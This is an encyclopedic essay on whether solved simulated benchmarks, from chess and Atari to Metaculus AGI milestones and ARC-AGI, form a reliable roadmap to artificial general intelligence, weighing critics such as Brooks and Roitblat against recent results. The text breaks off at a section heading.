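# Simulated benchmarks as a roadmap to artificial general intelligence

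## What a simulated benchmark is and what a roadmap to AGI would have to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. To estimate how near AGI is, people often look at simulated benchmarks, which are scored tests run in software that stands in for some part of the world, such as a game, a virtual robot or a mock business. AI systems have solved many of these tests, one after another. Some researchers and forecasters treat the series as a roadmap, counting each solved test as a completed stage and using the unsolved ones to judge the distance left. Critics reply that success at a narrow simulated task is weak evidence of how a system would perform in the open world.

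Part of the difficulty is that definitions of AGI differ on whether a general system needs physical skill. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, lists many of the proposed tests in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and finds no generally accepted one. Alan Turing's imitation game requires only conversation, while the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that intelligence requires a body. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, cites that view but treats perception and movement as equipment that engineers can add to a system, separate from intelligence itself. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the forecasting panel LEAP counts a system as AGI if it outperforms top-decile experts on 90% of non-physical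 work at no more than five times the human cost.

Others use the word but don't say what they mean by it, so nobody can check their claims until someone names a test. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether the model qualified (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

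### Benchmarks, simulators and policies

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that different systems can face the same test. The mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, can serve as one. *Language Tasks and Language Games* (Schlangen, 2019) defines a task as a mapping from inputs to outputs that has to fit a description, such as "translate this sentence", and a dataset as examples of correct pairs. A simulator is also a mapping, from an action to the resulting state of the environment. A chess program, for instance, takes a move and returns the new position.

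According to Schlangen, a simulator also comes with a description of the real thing it models, so one can check whether the software follows its specification and whether the specification matches the original. Simulations of chess and Go match the original completely, because the simulated game is the game. A simulator can only approximate the inside of a house as seen by an agent moving through it. The agent's body is arguably part of that environment, so a full simulator would have to model the body too.

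An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In an Atari game, the policy turns the screen image into a joystick movement. Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 game about exploring an underground temple, picking up a key earns points, so training makes the moves that led to the key more likely.

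Large language models usually play a game using their general training and act through a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can use. The harness can greatly affect the score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to the AGI Society. The higher score also illustrates saturation, when the best systems score so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. Saturation can happen quickly. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

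The most useful ways to distinguish simulated benchmarks are by whether the tasks stay fixed and whether the system knows the rules. Chess has a fixed task and known rules. *Montezuma's Revenge* has the same rooms every time, but a player with only the screen and the controls must find out what is deadly and what opens a door. The dungeon game NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, but its source code is public, so a system can look up the rules. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which was allowed to consult that code and build its own harness, won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. A test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which is on the AGI Society's list, has changing tasks and hidden rules. It generates new interactive environments and works for agents of very different ability.

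Both features come in degrees. NetHack's dungeon varies but its rules and goal do not, so it is still a static benchmark, meaning a test whose tasks, rules and goals are fixed in advance and do not change in response to the systems tested. A test does change when a human examiner chooses each question after hearing the last answer. The same rules can also be hidden from one system and familiar to another. Minecraft, a game of building and survival in a vast generated landscape, comes with little instruction for newcomers, but a language model was presumably trained on years of players' guides to it. *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) reports that in October 2026 four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, in just over a day of play. They wrote 2,783 small programs and used about $520 worth of computation.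 The experimenters had set a single goal beforehand, even though the game's world is so open.

### Forecasters' milestones

Forecasters have used games as markers of AI progress for at least a decade. A 2016 survey asked AI experts when a system would beat professional game testers at all Atari games without game-specific knowledge, and Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, judged that DeepMind's Agent57 had probably done so. In Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024), 18 forecasters gave a median date of July 2029 for winning the puzzle game. Forecasters on the LEAP panel also predict METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete by how long those tasks take humans.

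The best-known milestones of this kind are two questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened in January 2020. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) followed in August with a stronger milestone. Each question lists four conditions, all of which a single system must meet.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
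|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots | Pass a Turing test whose judges actively try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Solve Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can settle | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages | Score 90% on problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises |
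| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |
| Median forecast, 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of forecasts | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The word "single" is important because it rules out a bundle of specialist programs. In the wording that Matuschak reproduces, the system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or to report its progress while it builds the model car. Only one of the eight conditions, the Atari game, is a simulated benchmark in the sense used here. The stronger question replaces the game with the physical car, and according to the wording in Longterm Wiki, one demonstration with the car or something sufficiently similar is enough.

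Metaculus showed the forecasts in the table between July and October 2026, from about 1,800 forecasters on the weaker question and 1,900 on the stronger. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the community expected weakly general AI in January 2026; a year earlier, it had expected it in October 2042. By late October 2025 the forecast was October 2027, and it has barely changed since. The forecast for the stronger question was June 2033 at that time and is now more than two years earlier.

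80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, objects that requiring robotics makes these criteria too strict. Longterm Wiki relays the opposite worry, that a system could pass every test and still lack the agency to replace human workers. LEAP's forecast gives some support to the second complaint. Its definition requires no physical skill, yet its panel's median date in spring 2026 was 2050, some twenty years after the Metaculus date for a system that can also build the car. The physical requirement can't explain this gap, because it should make the Metaculus date later. Part of the gap may come from the two groups being made up of different forecasters, and a good part of the rest probably comes from LEAP requiring expert performance across most kinds of office work, instead of a short list of exams like Metaculus's.

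### Three claims in one phrase

People who call a list like this a reliable roadmap are making three claims, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

**The score measures a real skill.** In Schlangen's reconstruction, the usual argument is that doing well at a task requires certain capabilities, which competent people have and use, so a system that does well must have acquired something similar. The argument fails if a system can do well some other way. Schlangen's example is visual question answering, where a program answers questions about a photograph. Soon after the first large dataset appeared, researchers found that programs could do competitively on it without seeing the photographs, because the wording of the questions revealed many of the answers. Games offer fewer such shortcuts. Kenny chose NetHack because a model can't win by explanation alone. It can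 explain a monster or a piece of equipment perfectly well and then fail to act on that information.

**The score predicts performance outside the simulator.** A system can learn a real skill that still depends on where it was learned. A virtual robot may learn to walk on a floor with one particular friction, then fall over on carpet. Engineers call the loss of performance between the simulator and the real world the sim-to-real gap. The claim holds trivially for chess, because there is nothing outside the game to predict. For a robot, a car or a mock shop, the only way to test the claim is to measure the same systems inside and outside the simulator and compare the results.

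**The order in which systems pass benchmarks shows the distance left to AGI.** This claim requires much more than the other two. One assumption is that general ability divides into parts which researchers can master one at a time and then join. Schlangen calls this a separability hypothesis and traces it to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who hoped in 1972 to build up knowledge of many "micro-worlds" and learn "how to knit them together". If the parts do not join, a system could pass every benchmark and still lack general intelligence.

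It also supposes that someone can tell in advance which stages come late, and the record here is poor. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, Todd reports, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem: an internal model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it, as the AGI Society records. The conditions for weakly general AI went wrong in a similar way. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, picked the Turing test as the hardest of the four, because it alone has an opponent. In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted that test as passed, along with the Winograd schemas and the SAT.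 Only the Atari game remained. (Mollick credited three different models with the three passes, which the single-system rule would not allow.)

Even if the order is right, a score may not measure the distance remaining. Todd admits misjudging this when forecasting. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark on which systems score 4% may be much closer to solved than it looks.

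*Montezuma's Revenge* shows how a test can satisfy the first claim and fail the third. GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans* describes an agent, trained in 2018, that typically found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level and occasionally found all of them. The agent was skilled at a game known for defeating learning programs, but it could do nothing else on the Metaculus list. Anyone who had counted the game as a completed stage on the way to AGI would have had the order backwards, because more than seven years later it was the only one of the four conditions that general-purpose systems had not been shown to meet. Perhaps they could not yet do it, or perhaps no developer had run the test under the question's rules.

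## The argument that simulated tasks cannot stand in for the world, and the replies

The case against reading simulated benchmarks as a roadmap is older than most of the benchmarks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an early version of it at MIT in 1990, and later critics have added points about logic and measurement. None of them states the whole argument, but their contributions fit together like this:

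1. Simulated tasks are narrow and fixed. Before the system starts, a designer has decided what it can observe, what it can do and what counts as success.
2. In the open world, working those things out is most of the difficulty.
3. A system can therefore succeed at a simulated task by a method that works only there, so its score does not show any wider competence.
4. Success on several such tasks adds little, because together they cover a tiny part of what a general intelligence has to handle.
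5. The research that solves one of these tasks contributes little to solving other problems.

*Conclusion:* a series of solved simulated benchmarks is weak evidence that AGI is near.

Only premises 1 and 2 are about simulation. The others would also apply to a written exam, so a critic who relies on them is not objecting to simulators in particular.

### Premise 1: a designer has already simplified the task

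Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, attacked AI research in which programs reasoned with symbols that stood for things in the world. In a classic exercise, a program had to work out how a monkey could reach some bananas, given a description of boxes, bananas and what was above what. Brooks pointed out that such a description suits only that exercise. A program that had to decide whether the bananas were rotten would need a quite different one. The programmer therefore had to know the task to choose the right description.

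In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) makes the same complaint about current models. He borrows Herbert Simon's term "well-structured problem" for a problem with a definite test of success and known sets of possible states and moves. Chess is well structured, but climate change isn't, because it isn't clear whether the problem is to remove carbon from the air, emit less of it or build flood barriers. He argues that when AI succeeds at something open-ended, a person has usually turned it into a well-structured problem first.

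Roitblat's example is Bongard problems, in which the solver sees six drawings that share a feature and six that lack it, and has to say what the feature is. In 2018 the researcher Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do passably well, but only after replacing the open question with a choice between two images and training the network on a million pictures built from 24 basic drawing elements. Roitblat gives Kharagorgiev most of the credit for the system's intelligence.

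Simulated tasks don't have to be this narrow, though. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed testing agents on games drawn at random from a description language, a notation in which a short text specifies the rules of a complete game. In *COMMAI*, Baroni, Joulin and colleagues at Facebook (2017) preferred a continuous stream of new tasks with no separate training period. In their starter set, the environment describes a pattern of letters in simple English, such as "AB or CD", and the learner has to judge whether a string fits the pattern or produce one that does. The letters change every time. Everything arrives as a stream of single bits, so the learner must also work out where each character begins and ends.

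Proposals like these weaken premise 1 but don't remove it, because the designer still chooses what can vary. Every task in the Facebook group's starter set is about strings of letters, and every game in the other proposal ends with a score.

Another reply is that much valuable work takes place on a computer. To test a system that fixes bugs, an examiner can give it the same code, tools and bug report that a programmer would get, so the task doesn't need to be simulated. This matters for definitions of AGI such as LEAP's, which cover only non-physical work. Even Roitblat accepts benchmarks when the benchmark task is the goal, as in reading X-ray images.

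But an examiner can do part of the job without noticing. Roitblat describes a 2024 study of medical diagnosis by Goh and colleagues, who compared doctors, some of whom could consult a language model, with the model working alone. The researchers spent considerable time refining the prompt, or written instruction, for the model working alone, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat attributes the difference in results to the quality of the prompts.

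### Premise 2: the simplification is most of the difficulty

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that reducing a messy scene to a few relevant facts is the essence of intelligence, and that when programmers do this themselves, they leave the program little to do but search. He therefore built robots that worked directly from their sensors, on the principle that "the world is its own best model".

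One of these robots, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans from people's desks. Its modules did not send each other messages. One module steered the robot until its arm lined up with a can, and the arm's module began to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers. Because Herbert did not predict what would happen next, a person could hand it a can and it would carry on as it would with a can from a desk.

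Brooks also appealed to evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that sensing and moving are much harder than reasoning, and that reasoning must be fairly simple for a creature that can already sense and move. He rejected the view that symbols were the key invention and that researchers could therefore skip the earlier stages, because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones.

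A model without a body solved Navier–Stokes decades ahead of researchers' median forecast, which fits Brooks's idea that reasoning is easier than it looks. But Brooks also held that a system has to ground its representations in the physical world to be intelligent at all, and he dismissed typed input and output as of no interest. Those views are now hard to maintain about mathematics.

Brooks admitted that his own approach also required some hope. Supporters of traditional AI, which had demonstrated sophisticated reasoning in impoverished settings, hoped that its ideas would carry over to complex ones. Brooks hoped that his robots, which did simple things reliably in complex settings, would become more sophisticated. He asked for patience with the comparison that gives his paper its title, writing that it would be unfair to claim that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because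 it does not play chess. Real-world tests also call for caution as measures of progress toward general intelligence, since a robot that collects cans in a real office is no closer to doing everything a person can do than a program that plays chess.

The strength of premise 2 also depends on how much of the simplifying people still do. Roitblat lists 17 human contributions to a language model's success, from the training data to the prompt, and only one by the machine, which adjusts its parameters. He calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt". The agents that beat NetHack and the Ender Dragon depended less on people because they wrote software for themselves, but people still chose the goal.

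### Premise 3: performance does not show competence

Brooks (2017) argued that AI demonstrations mislead because people judge general competence from a single performance, a theme he developed from his essay *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). Such judgments about strangers are usually right, because performance and competence go together in people. In his example, someone describes a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park, and listeners assume that the speaker also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a person can eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer questions of any kind.

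Roitblat points out that inferring general intelligence from a passed test is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because the system may have passed some other way. Similarly, Roitblat writes, missing cookies do not reveal who took them. Schlangen gives the example of programs that answered questions about photographs without seeing them.

This is correct as logic but too strict as a rule for weighing evidence. Missing cookies do narrow the list of suspects if only two people were in the house. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a system *without* general intelligence would pass. Suppose a generally intelligent system would pass a test 90% of the time, and an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the system being tested is generally intelligent. If narrow systems pass 60% of the time, perhaps because the answers are online, a pass raises the observer's estimate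 to only about 14%. If narrow systems pass just 5% of the time, a pass raises it to about 67%.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, gives a reason to expect narrow systems to pass often. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Measuring it requires accounting for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it had, and how far the tasks required it to go beyond that experience. With unlimited priors or experience, developers can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but hardly generalizes. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, applies this to chess and Go, where training data and prior knowledge can inflate performance. If two chess programs start with the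 same knowledge and reach the same rating, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

The commentary welcomes this definition but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency. Tests based on the definition may also fail to measure intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. Roitblat describes how a developer might beat ARC-AGI without any reasoning by the model, by generating the possible grid patterns, paying people to label the transformation in each, and training the model to report the labels. For an employer who only wants a job done, skill may be enough, however inefficiently the system acquired it. The definition of AGI used here, a system that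 can *learn and do* what people can, requires both skill and the ability to acquire it.

A test can also be useful without measuring intelligence, as long as it predicts something people care about. Human intelligence tests work partly this way. Schools have used vocabulary as an indicator because it tends to correlate with other abilities, even though knowing many words is not the same as being intelligent. Roitblat objects that training breaks such links in machines. He notes that twenty hours of practice adds 115 points to a student's SAT score, and a language model has had access to far more practice material than that.

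Researchers can check whether the links survive. Suppose three robot policies succeed in 90%, 70% and 40% of simulated trials, but in only 50%, 30% and 10% of real ones. The simulator overestimates each policy's success rate by 30 to 40 percentage points but puts the policies in the right order. The rank correlation, which measures how closely two tests agree on order on a scale from -1 to 1, is therefore 1. A developer could safely use the simulator to choose the best policy, but not to decide whether the robot was ready for customers. Developers would also have to check the agreement again for new policies, because training for the simulator can destroy it.

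### Premise 4: a few tasks cover too little

The most ambitious attempt to define what a general test would have to cover is by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They reviewed the definitions that psychologists had proposed and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, fails by this standard, because a change to the rules of chess would have made it useless without human help, while Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player. They then turned the definition into a formula for the universal intelligence, Υ, of an agent π:

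Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ whose behavior a computer program can describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which by definition never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favor agents that follow Occam's razor by preferring the simplest explanation of what they have observed.

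Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The measure is still useful for working out how much a benchmark score can prove.

Suppose an agent consists of memorized winning moves for three games and does nothing anywhere else. If the shortest programs for the games are 10, 12 and 15 bits long, which is unrealistically short but keeps the numbers readable, the games have weights of 1/1,024, 1/4,096 and 1/32,768. The agent earns the maximum reward of 1 in each, so together they add about 0.00125 to its universal intelligence. The rest of its score comes only from environments that give reward whatever the agent does.

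The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, so a perfect score on the three games shows only that an agent's universal intelligence lies between 0.00125 and 1. A brilliant learner would get the same perfect score as the memorizer. The lower bound is even smaller for more realistic games. If a game's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, or 125 typed characters, its weight is about 10^−301, and perfect scores on a hundred such games would give a lower bound of only about 10^−299.

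The memorizer succeeds because its developer knew the games in advance. Schaul and colleagues suggested estimating the sum by drawing games at random, in proportion to their weights, and averaging the agent's rewards. To make this practical, they replaced K with the length of a game's description plus the logarithm of its running time, and gave each agent a time limit. The agent can practice on a game until it chooses to begin the scored phase, after which it cannot return to practicing.

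Memorized moves don't help an agent with games drawn after it is finished. Random sampling also gives a much better guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, the mean reward over 100 independently drawn games is within about 0.14 of the agent's true average with at least 95% confidence. With 1,000 games, it is within about 0.04, no matter how many games the language can describe.

So premise 4 holds for tasks that developers know beforehand, but results on a fresh random sample can be strong evidence of how a system would perform across the family of tasks it comes from. They are not evidence of performance outside that family, and Schaul and colleagues accept that limiting the test to games makes it less general. Collecting more existing games would not solve this. Baroni and colleagues expect such a collection to be "ragtag", with no clear common purpose. They consider individual games too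 simple as tests of general AI, because researchers end up developing strategies for one game, and too complex, because handling a game's images and dynamics takes so much computing power and specialist knowledge.

Brooks would not have accepted more puzzles as a solution either. He complained of "puzzlitis", the habit of demonstrating generality on the most obscure cases. Such cases rarely come up in practice, and solving them makes a system more complicated and less robust. Legg and Hutter's formula has a related weakness as a guide to AGI, because it gives most weight to tiny abstract environments and hardly any to something as complicated as a kitchen. An agent could fail at every human job and lose almost none of its score. The toy example therefore makes benchmarks look worse than they are to anyone who mainly cares about human tasks. Chollet avoids the problem by measuring general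 AI against human intelligence and asking that it start from basic knowledge similar to ours.

### Premise 5: the research does not carry over

Researchers used to argue that serious progress on chess would produce insights and techniques for real-world problems. Schaul and colleagues' verdict is "well, no". Roitblat explains that the most successful chess programs relied on searching a tree of moves and countermoves, a much simpler problem than building the general intelligence that some had thought chess would require.

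But the same paper by Schaul and colleagues contains a counterexample, in which a method transferred even though the agent built with it could not. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used what was arguably the first reinforcement learning algorithm, and it started a major branch of modern AI research. The program could only play checkers, but researchers went on to apply reinforcement learning to many other games and to robots.

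This defends benchmarks better as research tools than as milestones. People transferred the checkers work to other problems, and nobody could have predicted from the checkers results how long that would take or where it would lead. Brooks says much the same about deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Its success took thirty years, and he says nobody saw it coming.

### The conclusion: has AGI already arrived?

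The dispute reached *Nature* in February 2026, when a group led by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current AI already has general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they consider increasingly demanding levels of evidence, as people do when they judge one another, rather than relying on one decisive test. The "Turing-test level" requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the "expert level" requires gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They hold that the best language models have reached both levels, and that the "superhuman level", which demands revolutionary discoveries, is unnecessary because few humans reach it.

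Their evidence, in an excerpt published as Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, includes a Turing test from March 2025. Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. The group concludes, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist.

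In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus rely mainly on premises 3 and 4. They write that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and that developers increasingly train models on the tests or on closely similar material. They compare language models to the pigeons in a 1964 experiment, which learned to pick out photographs of people, including new ones, but presumably could not reason about people. They also cite a study of how people and models judge the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while models gave confident answers.

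Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse the other side of redefining AGI, and name Legg and Hutter's definition as one of the original standards. That definition does not suit their argument, because it judges intelligence by behavior without regard to the underlying mechanism, which is what they object to. Legg and Hutter count only reward and place no limits on how an agent works inside. By this standard, a difference in mechanism matters only if it leads to failures in some environments. The news study is therefore relevant, because a confident answer based on thin evidence will sometimes be wrong.

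The economic part of their reply is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They add that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But Brooks, who is himself skeptical of excited claims about AGI, has explained why businesses can be slow to adopt any new technology. In 2017 he saw factories using computers that ran Windows 3.0, released in 1990, because the old machines still worked. Low returns may show that companies have not reorganized around AI, however capable it is.

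*Turing cycles* (2026) also points out a gap in the opposing argument, where Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI." Their evidence shows roughly that a system can reason well across many subjects, but a system might do that without being able to learn and do nearly everything a person can. The two sides would disagree less if they distinguished between these abilities.

Chen and colleagues also attack the critics' record, arguing that a hypothesis revised after every AI success to predict failure just beyond it is closer to dogma than to science. The record is poor. In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student after one month of a first programming course. Language models now write long programs and can answer his questions about Frisbees. In 2025 Roitblat wrote that current models would not be able to solve "insight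 problems", which require a new way of seeing the question, unless someone had already published the answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI proofs of open problems in early 2026 as mostly rapid search and recombination of known techniques, and noted that some of those problems had remained open only because few people had looked at them. That explanation does not apply to the Navier–Stokes problem, which many mathematicians have studied.

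A critic can answer that each of these barriers was an imperfect test, so passing it proves no more than passing the last one. Roitblat defends moving the goalposts on these grounds, and his defense is consistent with premise 3. But the same reasoning would excuse any failed prediction. The critics named these barriers because they thought a system without general intelligence could not pass them. Now that AI systems have passed them, the critics must either count this as some evidence of generality or admit that they, like the forecasters, are poor judges of what a narrow system can do.

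## Chess, Go, Atari and StarCraft: what mastering games foretold

Games can help check such judgments because enough time has passed to see what followed. Between 1997 and 2020, AI systems beat the world chess champion, one of the strongest Go players, a human benchmark on 57 Atari games and professionals at two complicated video games. Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2026) that after the Go victory, audiences wanted to know whether computers had finally become intelligent.

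### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by 3½ games to 2½, a year after an earlier version had lost to him 4–2. It used a search function to look ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function to score the positions it reached, a design Plaat traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Human experts wrote the rules for scoring positions, and Deep Blue also drew on databases of openings and endgames, but it did not learn by playing.

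Deep Blue's designers made no claims about the future of AI in their paper on the system, but journalists did. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) collected reactions to several game-playing systems. A *Weekly Standard* article called Deep Blue's play in the first game mere calculation, saw creativity and humanity in its win in the second, and imagined future machines with consciousness and free will. Chess programs instead became much better at chess than any person, as Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* notes.

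### Atari

Researchers who wanted something broader than a chess machine could test one algorithm on many games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that let programs play hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. The aim was to encourage algorithms with "general competency", able to handle many tasks without special tailoring. Atari games were suitable because they were varied, interesting to people and made by outsiders, so researchers could not shape the test to fit their own methods. As a further safeguard, the paper proposed adjusting an algorithm on a few games and then testing it on games that had played no part in its design. It described competence across Atari as an achievable stepping stone towards the long-term goal of general competency.

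They meant that the learning algorithm was general. It usually starts from scratch on each game and produces a separate player for it, so good scores on fifty games come from fifty specialists trained in the same way.

OpenAI's Universe, released in December 2016, let agents use more than a thousand environments, including browser games and websites, through screen pixels and a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in some of these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, and said that this would be a major step toward general intelligence. It later replaced Universe with a simpler platform for console games.

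The best-known Atari result came from DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN). It received only the screen, the score and the list of possible actions, and it used the same settings for every game. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that DQN reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level in over half of 49 games. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall. Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN the first general-purpose learning agent of its kind, and hoped the technology would one day help with climate science or let users ask Google to plan a backpacking trip through Europe.

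DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of continuous play. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), this was almost 500 times as much practice as the human it was compared with had, yet in *Frostbite*, a game about building an igloo, DQN scored less than 10% of the human level.

DeepMind's Agent57 finally beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) gave it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations and trained 32 related policies, some mostly seeking novelty and others mostly seeking points. A controller chose among them according to how well each had recently scored. Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but *Skiing* took 78 billion, about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. *Skiing* rewards the agent only at the end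 of a run, so the agent has to work out which of thousands of earlier actions slowed it down. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) cut the practice needed to beat all 57 benchmarks to 390 million frames per game, or about 75 days.

The limit on playing time helps explain why *Montezuma's Revenge* stayed on the Metaculus list for so long. The question allows less than 100 hours of play, which is 21.6 million frames. Agent57 needed over 5 billion frames to pass the human benchmark on that game, more than 230 times the limit. By 2020 the game was solved in the sense that mattered to most Atari researchers, but learning it within that limit would have been a different achievement.

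### Go, StarCraft and Dota 2

Go programs had been stuck at the level of strong amateurs for years, and Plaat writes that experts expected grandmaster play to be at least a decade away. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. It used neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning, and a tree search to explore where those moves led. The networks learned first from human games and then from self-play, in which a program plays versions of itself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) estimates that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee 50,000 in his life.

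AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, learned without any human games and beat the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero then used a similar method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and beat the leading programs in each. Its developers said it had mastered the games from a blank slate. Canaan and colleagues summarize a paper in which the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that people had supplied the tree search and the rules, and that the system needed more training to handle variations of a game. One press article went much further than the developers, calling AlphaGo Zero "smart and self-aware".

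In StarCraft II, players build armies and fight in real time without seeing the whole map. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded human games, then trained by self-play, with each agent playing the equivalent of up to 200 years. It beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private matches. These early agents could observe everything visible on the map at once. MaNa then won a live match against a new version that had to move its view around the map, as human players do. Later in 2019, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, playing against people on the European server.

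OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a battle between two teams of five. In April 2019, after about 45,000 years of self-play, it defeated OG, the world champions. OpenAI then let the public play it for four days. It won 99.4% of its competitive games, although one team found a way to beat it ten times in a row. The reduced set of characters used in the OG match helped it, as did direct access to information, such as the health of every visible unit, that a person would have to collect by clicking on the units one at a time.

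OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes games as stepping stones toward real-world problems and argues that complex video games begin to capture the complexity of the real world. Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, were more cautious about what could be learned from matches in such games. Each match tested a single, very expensive system in one setting, so nobody could tell which parts of the system mattered or how it would do if the problem changed slightly.

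### Changing the game slightly

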